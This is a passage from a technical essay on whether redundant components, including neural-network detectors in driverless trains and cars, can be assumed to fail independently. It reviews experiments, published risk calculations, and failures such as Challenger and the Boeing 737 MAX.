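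Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would imply about 127 if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when independence would imply less than one. Eight failed together on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

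One pair of programs in their tables is exactly at the upper Fréchet bound. The program from Virginia failed 323 times, and the one from Irvine failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed. Multiplying the two failure rates would have predicted 0.3 joint failures. The pair's error correlation is 0.59.

Some of the shared mistakes came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be more likely to survive testing, because the people who write tests find the same things difficult. If so, testing would improve each program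 but increase the correlation between the remaining failures.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a vote among three. Redundancy still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18, but the factor would have been more than 600 if the programs had failed independently.

### The dispute over the experiment

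The reply addresses criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They had argued that more rigorous development would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and that their own experiment with six programs had produced different results. In that experiment, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

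Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults, and that the UCLA study had never tested for independence. The study also used only 1,000 inputs to simulate operation. Six programs like those from Virginia and Irvine would probably not have failed together even once on so few inputs, so a lack of coincident failures would have been little evidence that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson also say that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

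A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, is a better answer to the critics, one of whom took part in it. It tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one used at UCLA. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also rejected independence. The departure from independence looks much smaller, though. A single program failed on 0.006 of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.0002, where independence would give about 0.0001. So the critics were wrong that a careful process restores independence, but the error from multiplying failure probabilities evidently varies a great deal between sets of programs.

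Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that does matter for the train. He argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failed programs agree on it. Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority of programs failed, because a system that produces no answer has also failed. In some systems, disagreement is harmless. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red if the programs disagreed. But two detectors that both miss an obstacle agree, so the train keeps going.

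Interest in N-version programming had mostly faded outside safety-critical work because of its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again.

### The beta factor

Hardware engineers have long accepted that redundant parts fail together, and they usually correct for it with a beta factor. This is the share β of a component's failures that take out the whole redundant group. The rest are independent, so for a pair

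P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

When p is small, β has almost the same effect as ρ. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the result is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, as in the table's row for a correlation of 0.1. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) uses a β of 10% for pressure transmitters in a worked example. At that value, adding a second transmitter reduces the failure probability by at most about a factor of ten. For the train's two detectors, a β of 10% would raise the joint miss rate from 0.0016 to 0.0053.

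The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its risk assessment handbook that the beta factor model includes only single failures and failures of the entire group. The NRC's own plant models instead use alpha factors, which are the shares of recorded failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. If 2% of events disable all three components in a group and each component fails once in 1,000 demands, those events alone contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability that all three fail together, whereas multiplying the three individual failure probabilities gives 10⁻⁹. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful where there is little data on common causes.

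That describes most learned components, but there is little to base a value on. The guidance that IEC (2010) publishes with its safety standard 61508 covers hardware-related common-cause failures. Engineers score a system's design and operation on a checklist and use the score to set β. Putting two computers in separate cabinets may improve the score and protects against fire and flooding, but it doesn't stop two networks from both mistaking a grey tarpaulin for an empty track. Estimating alpha factors requires years of failure records, which a new detector doesn't have. Neither method lets the value change with the mix of inputs, although the correlation between learned components does.

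### Measured correlations between neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, measured the correlation for pairs of small image classifiers. One task was to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, and the other used CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair either shared their training data or learned from separate halves of it. Their architectures and their methods for setting initial weights could each be the same or different. The researchers repeated every combination ten times.

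| | Letters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same training data | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Error correlation, separate training data | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Accuracy, same training data | 91% | 72% |
| Accuracy, separate training data | 90% | 66% |

Only changing the training data had much effect on the correlation between the classifiers' errors. Changing the architecture or the initial weights moved it by 0.01 at most. Even when all three differed, the correlation was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for CIFAR-10. When one of two such letter classifiers was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62% of the time, compared with 10% overall.

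These classifiers are far less reliable than a safety component, so the correlation of 0.6 may not carry over to components that fail once in 1,000 demands. It could be lower there, or higher if the only remaining failures are on the hardest inputs. The architectures were also very similar, since one just had an extra layer. Still, the experiment shows that separate training alone doesn't justify multiplying failure probabilities.

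### Confident outputs

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test pictures into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to about 0.25 for pairs of networks that differed in every respect. In the least uncertain group, it was 0.99 or 1. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too.

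Part of this is close to automatic, though it sounds alarming for anyone who hopes to trust outputs on which two confident networks agree. Two networks that give the same label are either both right or both wrong. For only one to be wrong, two confident networks must give different labels, which is rare.

Small numbers of errors may also explain part of the near-perfect correlation. Confident networks make few mistakes, and if a group contains only three errors and both networks share them, the correlation is exactly 1. The paper doesn't give the number of errors in each group. It also doesn't discuss wrong labels, which would raise the correlation too. If a clear picture of a "q" is labelled "g", two good networks will confidently answer "q" and both will count as wrong. Some of the correlation could therefore come from faults in the test data, but we can't tell how much without checking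 the individual pictures.

The usual remedy, accepting only confident outputs, lowers each network's error rate but doesn't make it safer to multiply those rates. In these tests, the errors that remained were the ones the networks shared.

### Training networks to fail differently

Training can perhaps make networks fail more independently. Gottschalk and colleagues added a training penalty that grows when one network gives a high probability to the other's wrong answer. With a very strong penalty, the correlation between two letter classifiers fell below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, bringing the correlation to around 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%.

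Errors in groups of five networks were far from independent. With ordinary training, all five were wrong on about 4% of the letters, whereas multiplying their error rates would predict a few letters in a million. The penalty lowered the 4% to about 3% at best. Another penalty, aimed directly at the correlation between errors, made the correlation negative but improved the group's results by less.

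Giving the networks different views had a larger effect. The researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit, each from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.24, and the special training no longer helped. All five networks were still wrong together on 3% of the digits, whereas the product of their error rates is about 0.1%.

The views were only a loose stand-in for different sensors, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. A radar doesn't need daylight, so it may detect an obstacle that darkness hides from a camera. That is a good reason to expect a lower correlation, but not a measurement of one. Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share a mounting, a power supply or the people who labelled their training data.

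### Proving that the correlation is low enough

Redundancy is appealing because it seems to make very low failure probabilities testable. If a system may fail at most once in a million demands, a direct test needs three million demands without a failure, by the 3/n rule. With two independent components, each would have to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and engineers could support that by testing each component on a few thousand demands.

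The saving depends on ρ being no larger than about 0.001, which engineers also have to show. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of demands on which both components ran. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that, even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is below r takes at least about 2.7/r² demands. For r = 0.001 that is 2.7 million demands, nearly the same number as testing the whole system directly would take.

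Their formula relies on an approximation that is rough for rare failures, but simple counting gives the same conclusion. Joint failures distinguish a correlated pair from an independent one. Two independent components of this quality fail together about once in a million demands, so an engineer has to watch millions of demands to find out whether a given pair does so more often.

For self-driving cars, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames in the most favourable case. Using two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it again to 37 billion. Butler and Finelli had already argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming separately written programs fail independently at very low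 failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

Redundancy still has a modest benefit when components fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate from the lowest correlations in their experiments that it could cut the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

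## Do published risk calculations for driverless trains and cars justify multiplying error rates?

In some published safety calculations for driverless trains and cars, redundancy lowers the estimated error rate by far more than a factor of ten. The obstacle detector in the freight-train assessment by Gleirscher and colleagues has three modules with two channels each. One channel in each module uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train keeps going only if all three modules report a clear track.

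The calculation starts from a miss rate of 4% per channel. This is an assumption, not a measurement of a real detector. Gleirscher and colleagues judge from published results that no channel can yet get below 2%, and they keep the miss rate as a variable so that engineers can insert their own figure. The rest is multiplication:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One module misses an obstacle | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 per demand |
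| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ per demand |
| Hourly rate at two demands a day | 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the system appears to be about 290 times better than required. A single module, which matches the invented train's pair of detectors, would fail 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (An online version of the paper gives this rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its inputs, but the error doesn't affect the final result.) Adding two more modules improves the calculated rate by a factor of 390,000, and the whole improvement depends on the modules failing independently.

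Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone can meet the target on freight trains running at up to 120 km/h if the modules are independent. They also model faults in each module's sensors and in the unit that compares its channels, but these faults barely change the result.

They expect independence within a module because its channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. Fog or snow could still blind both cameras, but they expect at least one channel to notice and stop the train, because fog produces a series of identical images without shapes and snow produces something like white noise. This reasoning applies to weather bad enough to wipe out the picture, but not to dusk or thin mist, when the pictures look normal and a dark obstacle barely stands out from the track.

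### Does the pixel test show that errors are independent?

The two channels might also fail together because they process pictures in similar ways, so Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for this similarity. For each picture of an obstacle, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two channels' essential pixels are statistically related. If the pixels are related, engineers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. If they aren't, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

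This conclusion doesn't follow, because the pattern of essential pixels doesn't determine whether the channel is right. The same pixels can lead to a correct answer at noon and a wrong one at dusk. Suppose each channel relies on either the top or the bottom half of an obstacle, chosen independently at random, and both channels miss the 40 darkest obstacles out of 1,000. The channels pass the test because their pixel patterns are independent, but they fail together on 40 obstacles, while multiplying their error rates predicts 1.6.

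The test can also reject channels whose errors are independent. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. As the obstacle's position changes from picture to picture, the pixels each channel relies on will change together, and the test will find a relationship.

Engineers could compare the two channels' misses directly instead. Out of 10,000 obstacles, two channels that each miss 4% would both miss about 16 if their errors were independent, and about 54 if their errors had a correlation of 0.1. A test set of that size is large but feasible, and it would let engineers measure the joint miss rate used in the fault tree.

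The system could still meet its target with a fair amount of dependence between the two channels in a module. If the three modules were independent, each could miss up to 1.06% of obstacles before the system failed to meet its target. That is more than six times the assumed 0.16% and corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.24 between the two channels. Dependence between modules is much more damaging, but Gleirscher and colleagues describe the pixel test only for the two channels within a module. They assume the modules are independent because each has different training and different image-recognition software.

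### How much sharing the target allows

Suppose that all three modules share a fraction f of their misses. The hourly rate is then at least 2/24 × 0.0016 × f:

| Share of module misses common to all three | Failures per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times lower |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
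| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |

To meet the target, the modules can share at most about one miss in 1,300. The pressure transmitter example in the previous section assumed that one failure in ten was shared.

The same limit applies to obstacles that no channel can detect, so they may make up at most 1.2 in every million demands. A fleet of 1,000 trains would face about 730,000 demands a year, so one such obstacle a year across the fleet would slightly exceed the limit.

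Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to look for overlooked types of obstacle. They sort pictures into classes that the network treats alike, then draw random pictures from a large database until every known class has appeared. They calculate how many more pictures they would need to draw to find another class of a given frequency, and if none turns up, they conclude that the list is complete. They offer this as an alternative to counting errors, which needs too many pictures when errors are rare. But the 3/n rule applies however engineers sort the pictures. Engineers would still need 2.5 million pictures to rule out, with 95% confidence, a class that makes up 1.2 in a million obstacles.

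Measuring the shared fraction directly requires just as much testing. Engineers would need 4,000 misses by one module, none of them shared by the other two, to show that f is below 0.075%. At 1.6 misses per 1,000 obstacles, that takes 2.5 million obstacles, as many as a failure-free test of the complete system would need. They could collect misses faster by choosing difficult obstacles, but they would then have to know how common such obstacles are on the railway.

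The paper acknowledges that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a fail-safe measure only against random hardware faults. It therefore recommends certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for errors left over from machine learning. Yet it uses a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the system need not detect triple faults. A miss shared by all three modules is a triple fault, and the stress test suggests this is the main risk.

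### Two sensing systems in one car

Developers of driverless cars have made a similar argument for even lower failure rates. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per million hours. They believe that society will tolerate far fewer deaths caused by machines and propose a goal of 10⁻⁹ per hour, inspired by airbags and aviation standards. Supporting a claim that a car meets this goal with road tests would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

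They propose treating planning and sensing separately. A formal set of driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is meant to ensure that the car's own decisions never cause an accident. For sensing, they want at least two independent subsystems capable of detecting every object, so that engineers can test each subsystem on recorded data. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough.

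That estimate is consistent with multiplying two failure rates. If two subsystems fail independently, each in 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ of all hours, both fail in 10⁻⁹ of all hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers could support the rate for one subsystem with about 95,000 failure-free hours, compared with three billion for the whole car. Independence would therefore reduce the testing needed by a factor of about 30,000.

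*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Intel, explicitly multiplies error rates. Many cars combine their cameras, radar and lidar into a single picture of the surroundings, and mud on a lens or a metal plate on the road can spoil that picture. Weast proposes two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each were only as safe as a human driver, with a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a crash per hour, the chance that both fail would be the square of that, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

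To meet a goal of one dangerous sensing failure in 10⁷ hours, Weast requires each of two subsystems to fail no more than once in 10⁴ hours, then multiplies the two rates to get one failure in 10⁸ hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10⁴-hour rate in a few months. Weast describes the resulting car as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's own figure for humans, one accident in 50,000 hours, implies 2,000 times.

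This argument confuses two meanings of independence. Two subsystems that can each drive the car alone don't necessarily fail independently, because both can miss the same dark object. To reach the goal of 10⁷ hours, the camera subsystem must work in at least 999 of every 1,000 hours in which the radar and lidar subsystem fails. The proposed test can't show this. It would take about 30,000 hours to support a rate of one failure in 10⁴ hours, and a subsystem that just met that rate would fail about three times during the test, which is far too few to show how often the other subsystem fails at the same time.

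There is also a problem with the units. Multiplying 10⁴ hours by 10⁴ hours gives 10⁸ hours only if an hour is the natural length of a failure. The same calculation in minutes gives 6 × 10⁹ hours, and in seconds it gives 3.6 × 10¹¹. If each subsystem fails at a rate λ and every failure lasts for a time τ, independent failures overlap at a rate of about

2 × λ² × τ.

With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour and failures that last half an hour, this gives Weast's figure of one overlap in 10⁸ hours. If dirt on a sensor went unnoticed for ten hours of driving, there would be one overlap in 5 million hours, which is too often to meet the goal even if the failures were perfectly independent. Probabilities per demand avoid this problem because both components face the same obstacle at the same moment.

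### Causes that sensors share

BMW's safety assessment starts with the same multiplication but adds further steps. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how the company assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

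To allow for the small sample, Werling and colleagues add 1 to the number of misses and 2 to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them fail with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car to support this figure would take about 100 times as many encounters. Werling and colleagues argue that independence is a suitable assumption for a first analysis because the sensors use different physical principles.

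Later they give a reason to doubt it. Radar and lidar software sometimes has trouble separating a stationary object from the background, so both sensors may miss the same object. Suppose the lidar is the sensor with one miss and the radar also misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the lidar misses. The probability that at least two sensors fail then rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 19 times the independent figure. The 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because the expected number of shared misses is only 0.2.

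Werling and colleagues argue that using different kinds of sensor can reduce the influence of shared causes but can't eliminate it, so the risk calculation has to include them. They estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They use experiments on a test track to find which conditions affect which sensors. They keep a condition with a weak effect in the model if it affects several sensors. They still assume independence for whatever the model leaves out, and they support that assumption with measures such as training the channels on separate data.

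The remaining assumption, independence, greatly reduces the testing needed. In another of their examples, the car's probability of failing to react to a partly blocked lane must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Testing this directly would take about two million trials without a failure. With three independent sensors and the same formula, about 2,450 trials without a miss by any sensor would be enough, so assuming independence would replace more than 99.8% of the testing.

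Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, have since catalogued how cameras, lidar and radar go wrong. They accept that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently for some causes. Direct sunlight, for example, can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. But their catalogue lists rain, snow and dirt as affecting all three types of sensor, which weakens the case for treating mud as a problem for the cameras alone.

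They identify three kinds of fault for which the assumption can fail:

- **Software faults.** A frozen image or a delay corrupts the data before the system combines the sensors.
- **Calibration faults.** Vibration can shift the sensors relative to each other, so that their measurements no longer line up although each sensor seems healthy.
- **Combined faults.** A cracked lens can let in moisture, for example, and the resulting distortion may look like ordinary variation in the scene.

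The catalogue explains how shared failures could arise, but not how often they do. Possenti and colleagues also released software that adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded sensor data. They haven't calibrated the severity of these faults against damaged sensors, and they advise engineers to treat the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. The software handles each sensor's data separately, so it can't measure how often real sensors fail together.

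### Ten frames of the same car

Multiplication can mislead even with only one sensor, because a camera takes many pictures of the same object. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) developed a method to connect errors in single frames to the crash risk of a whole car. In one example, a car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic. If it misjudges the position of an approaching vehicle in several frames, it may estimate that vehicle's speed wrongly and turn into its path.

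Most of their calculation doesn't assume independence. In simplified form, it is

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and error sequence).

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, as at a correctly calculated AND gate, so the product is exact. Engineers may assume independence when they estimate the probability of an error sequence from the error rate in single frames. Salay and colleagues consider it acceptable to treat successive frames as independent if rain causes the errors, but not if the cause is the way the other vehicle's surface reflects light, because that problem continues in every frame.

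Suppose a detector takes ten frames of each car, like the train in the earlier example, and misses the car in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss a car in all ten frames with probability 10⁻¹⁰. But if one car in 1,000 has a surface that the detector can never recognise, the probability is at least 10⁻³, ten million times higher. The overall miss rate per frame could still be 10%, with the detector missing the other 999 cars in 9.9% of frames, so an engineer who pooled the frames from all the cars would measure the same rate in both cases.

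If a faster camera took 20 frames in the same time instead of ten, assuming independent errors would lower the combined error probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, although the extra frames would show the same car in the same light.

Even the assumption about rain holds only if the rain is always equally heavy. Suppose the detector misses 50% of frames in the heaviest tenth of wet encounters and 5.6% in the rest. The average is still 10%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴, which is about a million times what it would be if the misses were independent.

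Engineers can avoid the problem by counting cars instead of frames. If they tested 3,000 different cars and the detector found each one in at least one of its ten frames, they could be 95% confident that it completely misses no more than one car in 1,000. This bound is much weaker than 10⁻¹⁰, but it requires no assumption about how one frame relates to the next.

### What each side accepts as evidence

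The proposals differ less over how to test single components than over what justifies combining the results:

| | Evidence about components | Grounds for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and colleagues | Random tests on a large database of obstacle pictures | Separate hardware, the pixel test, and different training and software |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | About 100,000 hours of recorded driving | Different types of sensor |
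| Weast | A few months of driving by 100 cars | Each subsystem can drive the car alone |
| Werling and colleagues | Fleet data and track experiments for each scenario | Experiments on shared causes, different sensors and separate training data |
| Salay and colleagues | Single-frame tests for each scenario and condition | A judgement about whether the cause persists between frames |

Possenti and colleagues give no reason to assume that errors are independent. They want cars to monitor whether the sensors agree and whether data arrive complete and on time. They also want developers to check any monitor trained on simulated faults against real degraded data.

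The experiments on shared causes are the strongest of these grounds, because engineers use them to look for the conditions that make several sensors fail. They can still miss a cause that nobody thought to test. A count of joint failures would include those from such causes if they occurred during the test, but it supports only modest claims. If the freight train's three modules faced 10,000 representative obstacles and never all missed the same one, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that all three fail together on at most 3 in 10,000 demands. At two demands a day, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or 250 times the target.

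## Which composed risk estimates misled the people who relied on them?

The freight-train assessment has no service record to check it against. The Space Shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and the mortgage securities that rating agencies graded before 2008 do have such records, but none of these cases involves a neural network. The Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018 did use learned components, but there was no published risk figure to compare with the crash.

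None of the four cases involved a formal risk calculation that used a model's own confidence score. The Epic sepsis score comes closer, because hospitals relied on a learned score that performed worse than its developer had reported, but they used it to trigger alerts. The four cases are still relevant because people made mistakes in choosing, combining or passing on the inputs, and engineers can make the same mistakes with a neural network's output.

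### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, and its crew of seven died. A rubber O-ring seal in one of the two solid rocket boosters had let hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

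The most important input was the probability that a booster would fail. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA required analysts to supplement the limited flight data with its own experts' opinions. The experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis of the system. Early calculations that used such opinions put the chance of losing the shuttle at about one in several thousand.

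Records of earlier rockets suggested a much higher failure rate. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones describes a study for a launch that would carry plutonium. The study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that these values had no quantitative justification.

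Suppose everything except the boosters had a failure probability of 1 in 5,000. Two boosters at 1 in 100,000 each would raise the total only from 0.0002 to 0.00022. At 1 in 100 each, they would raise it to 0.0202, or about 1 in 50. The addition at the OR gate is correct in both cases, but changing the booster estimate alone changes the total by a factor of about 90.

NASA officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets didn't apply, because a crewed vehicle's chance of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". They also preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities. Feynman replied that the engineers' judgement differed enormously from the managers'. He estimated the main engines' reliability from their own record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that there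 would be at least one more surprise failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for 500 seconds per mission, so that is one failure in 500 uses, whereas the managers again put the figure at 1 in 100,000.

Earlier successful flights gave little support to the managers' estimate. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss per flight is below about 12%. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded O-rings to a depth of a third of their radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood how they were behaving. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis that found the near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher failure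 probability.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The table compares that record with several estimates. The Wiggins and Weatherwax figures come from a historical comparison in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports the 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 78 figures.

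| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| NASA before Challenger, according to its shuttle operations director | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Study for NASA after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |

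The comparison is rough because the shuttle's risk changed over 30 years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned by the end of the programme to recalculate the risk of early flights. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after major events, such as the two accidents, had revealed its main causes. Press coverage quoted by collectSPACE puts the recalculated risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, but Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. With the press figures, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss would have been only about 7%, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculated risks are somewhat too high.

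Even a careful calculation in 1986 would have underestimated the risk. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the retrospective model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have predicted. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, that assessment would have given about 1 in 50. The managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000, so careful analysis could have removed most of the error.

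The remaining factor comes from events that analysts leave out or underestimate, a problem that also affects systems other than the shuttle. A 1970s study of US nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. Two of the three, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved causes that the study had not modelled. For early rockets, they estimate that total risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and about 3 times for Atlas. The ratio was close to 1 for Delta, whose engineers had already replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. A driverless train with a new kind of detector is more like the first Soyuz rockets than Delta, so its total risk may be well above its known risk.

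### Did the low estimate cause the accident?

Jones traces the accident to the Apollo programme. An Apollo analysis had put the chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator ended such work because he feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". In Jones's view, the shuttle's designers then accepted risks they had never calculated, such as having no escape system for the crew.

According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the Apollo figure was so pessimistic because analysts had used cautious failure probabilities for the subsystems instead of average ones. If 20 subsystems each fail 1% of the time, the mission succeeds 82% of the time. If an analyst cautiously enters 10% for each, the calculated chance of success falls to 12%. Underconfident scores from many learned components would compound in the same way, and managers who see an absurd result may stop trusting the method.

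The evidence that a better risk estimate would have saved Challenger is weaker. The Weatherwax estimate of 1 in 35 already existed, and NASA kept flying. The decision to launch on an unusually cold day depended more directly on the belief that O-ring erosion was acceptable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, defends the managers against the charge of misconduct. She found that they followed NASA's rules and sincerely accepted the erosion as a known risk after formal reviews. In her account, each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Feynman also allowed that managers might have believed their own figure. If they did, the shuttle is an even clearer warning, because an organisation can follow its procedures and still put an unsupported probability into them.

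### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed its nose up. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS did this when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

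On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a reading about 20 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar false reading, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this classification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem easily, correct it at once without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. To check the classification, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it.

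The simulator didn't reproduce the cause of the movement. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. The crews therefore had to find one fault among several alarms. The probability of losing the aircraft is

P(false reading) × P(crew does not recover | false reading).

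Boeing tested how crews respond when only the stabiliser moves, but the second factor should reflect how they respond to a false sensor reading with all its effects. One sensor fault triggered MCAS and also made the crew's task harder, so it was a common cause of both failures at the AND gate.

The classification also determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. A "major" hazard didn't require a fault tree, and Boeing didn't build one for unintended activation. Over 17 years, 737s had 25 stick-shaker activations around takeoff, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is roughly one in ten million hours. The usual limits are one in 100,000 hours for a major failure, one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. Under these limits, a failure that happens about once in ten million hours is acceptable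 only if pilots can keep it from becoming catastrophic.

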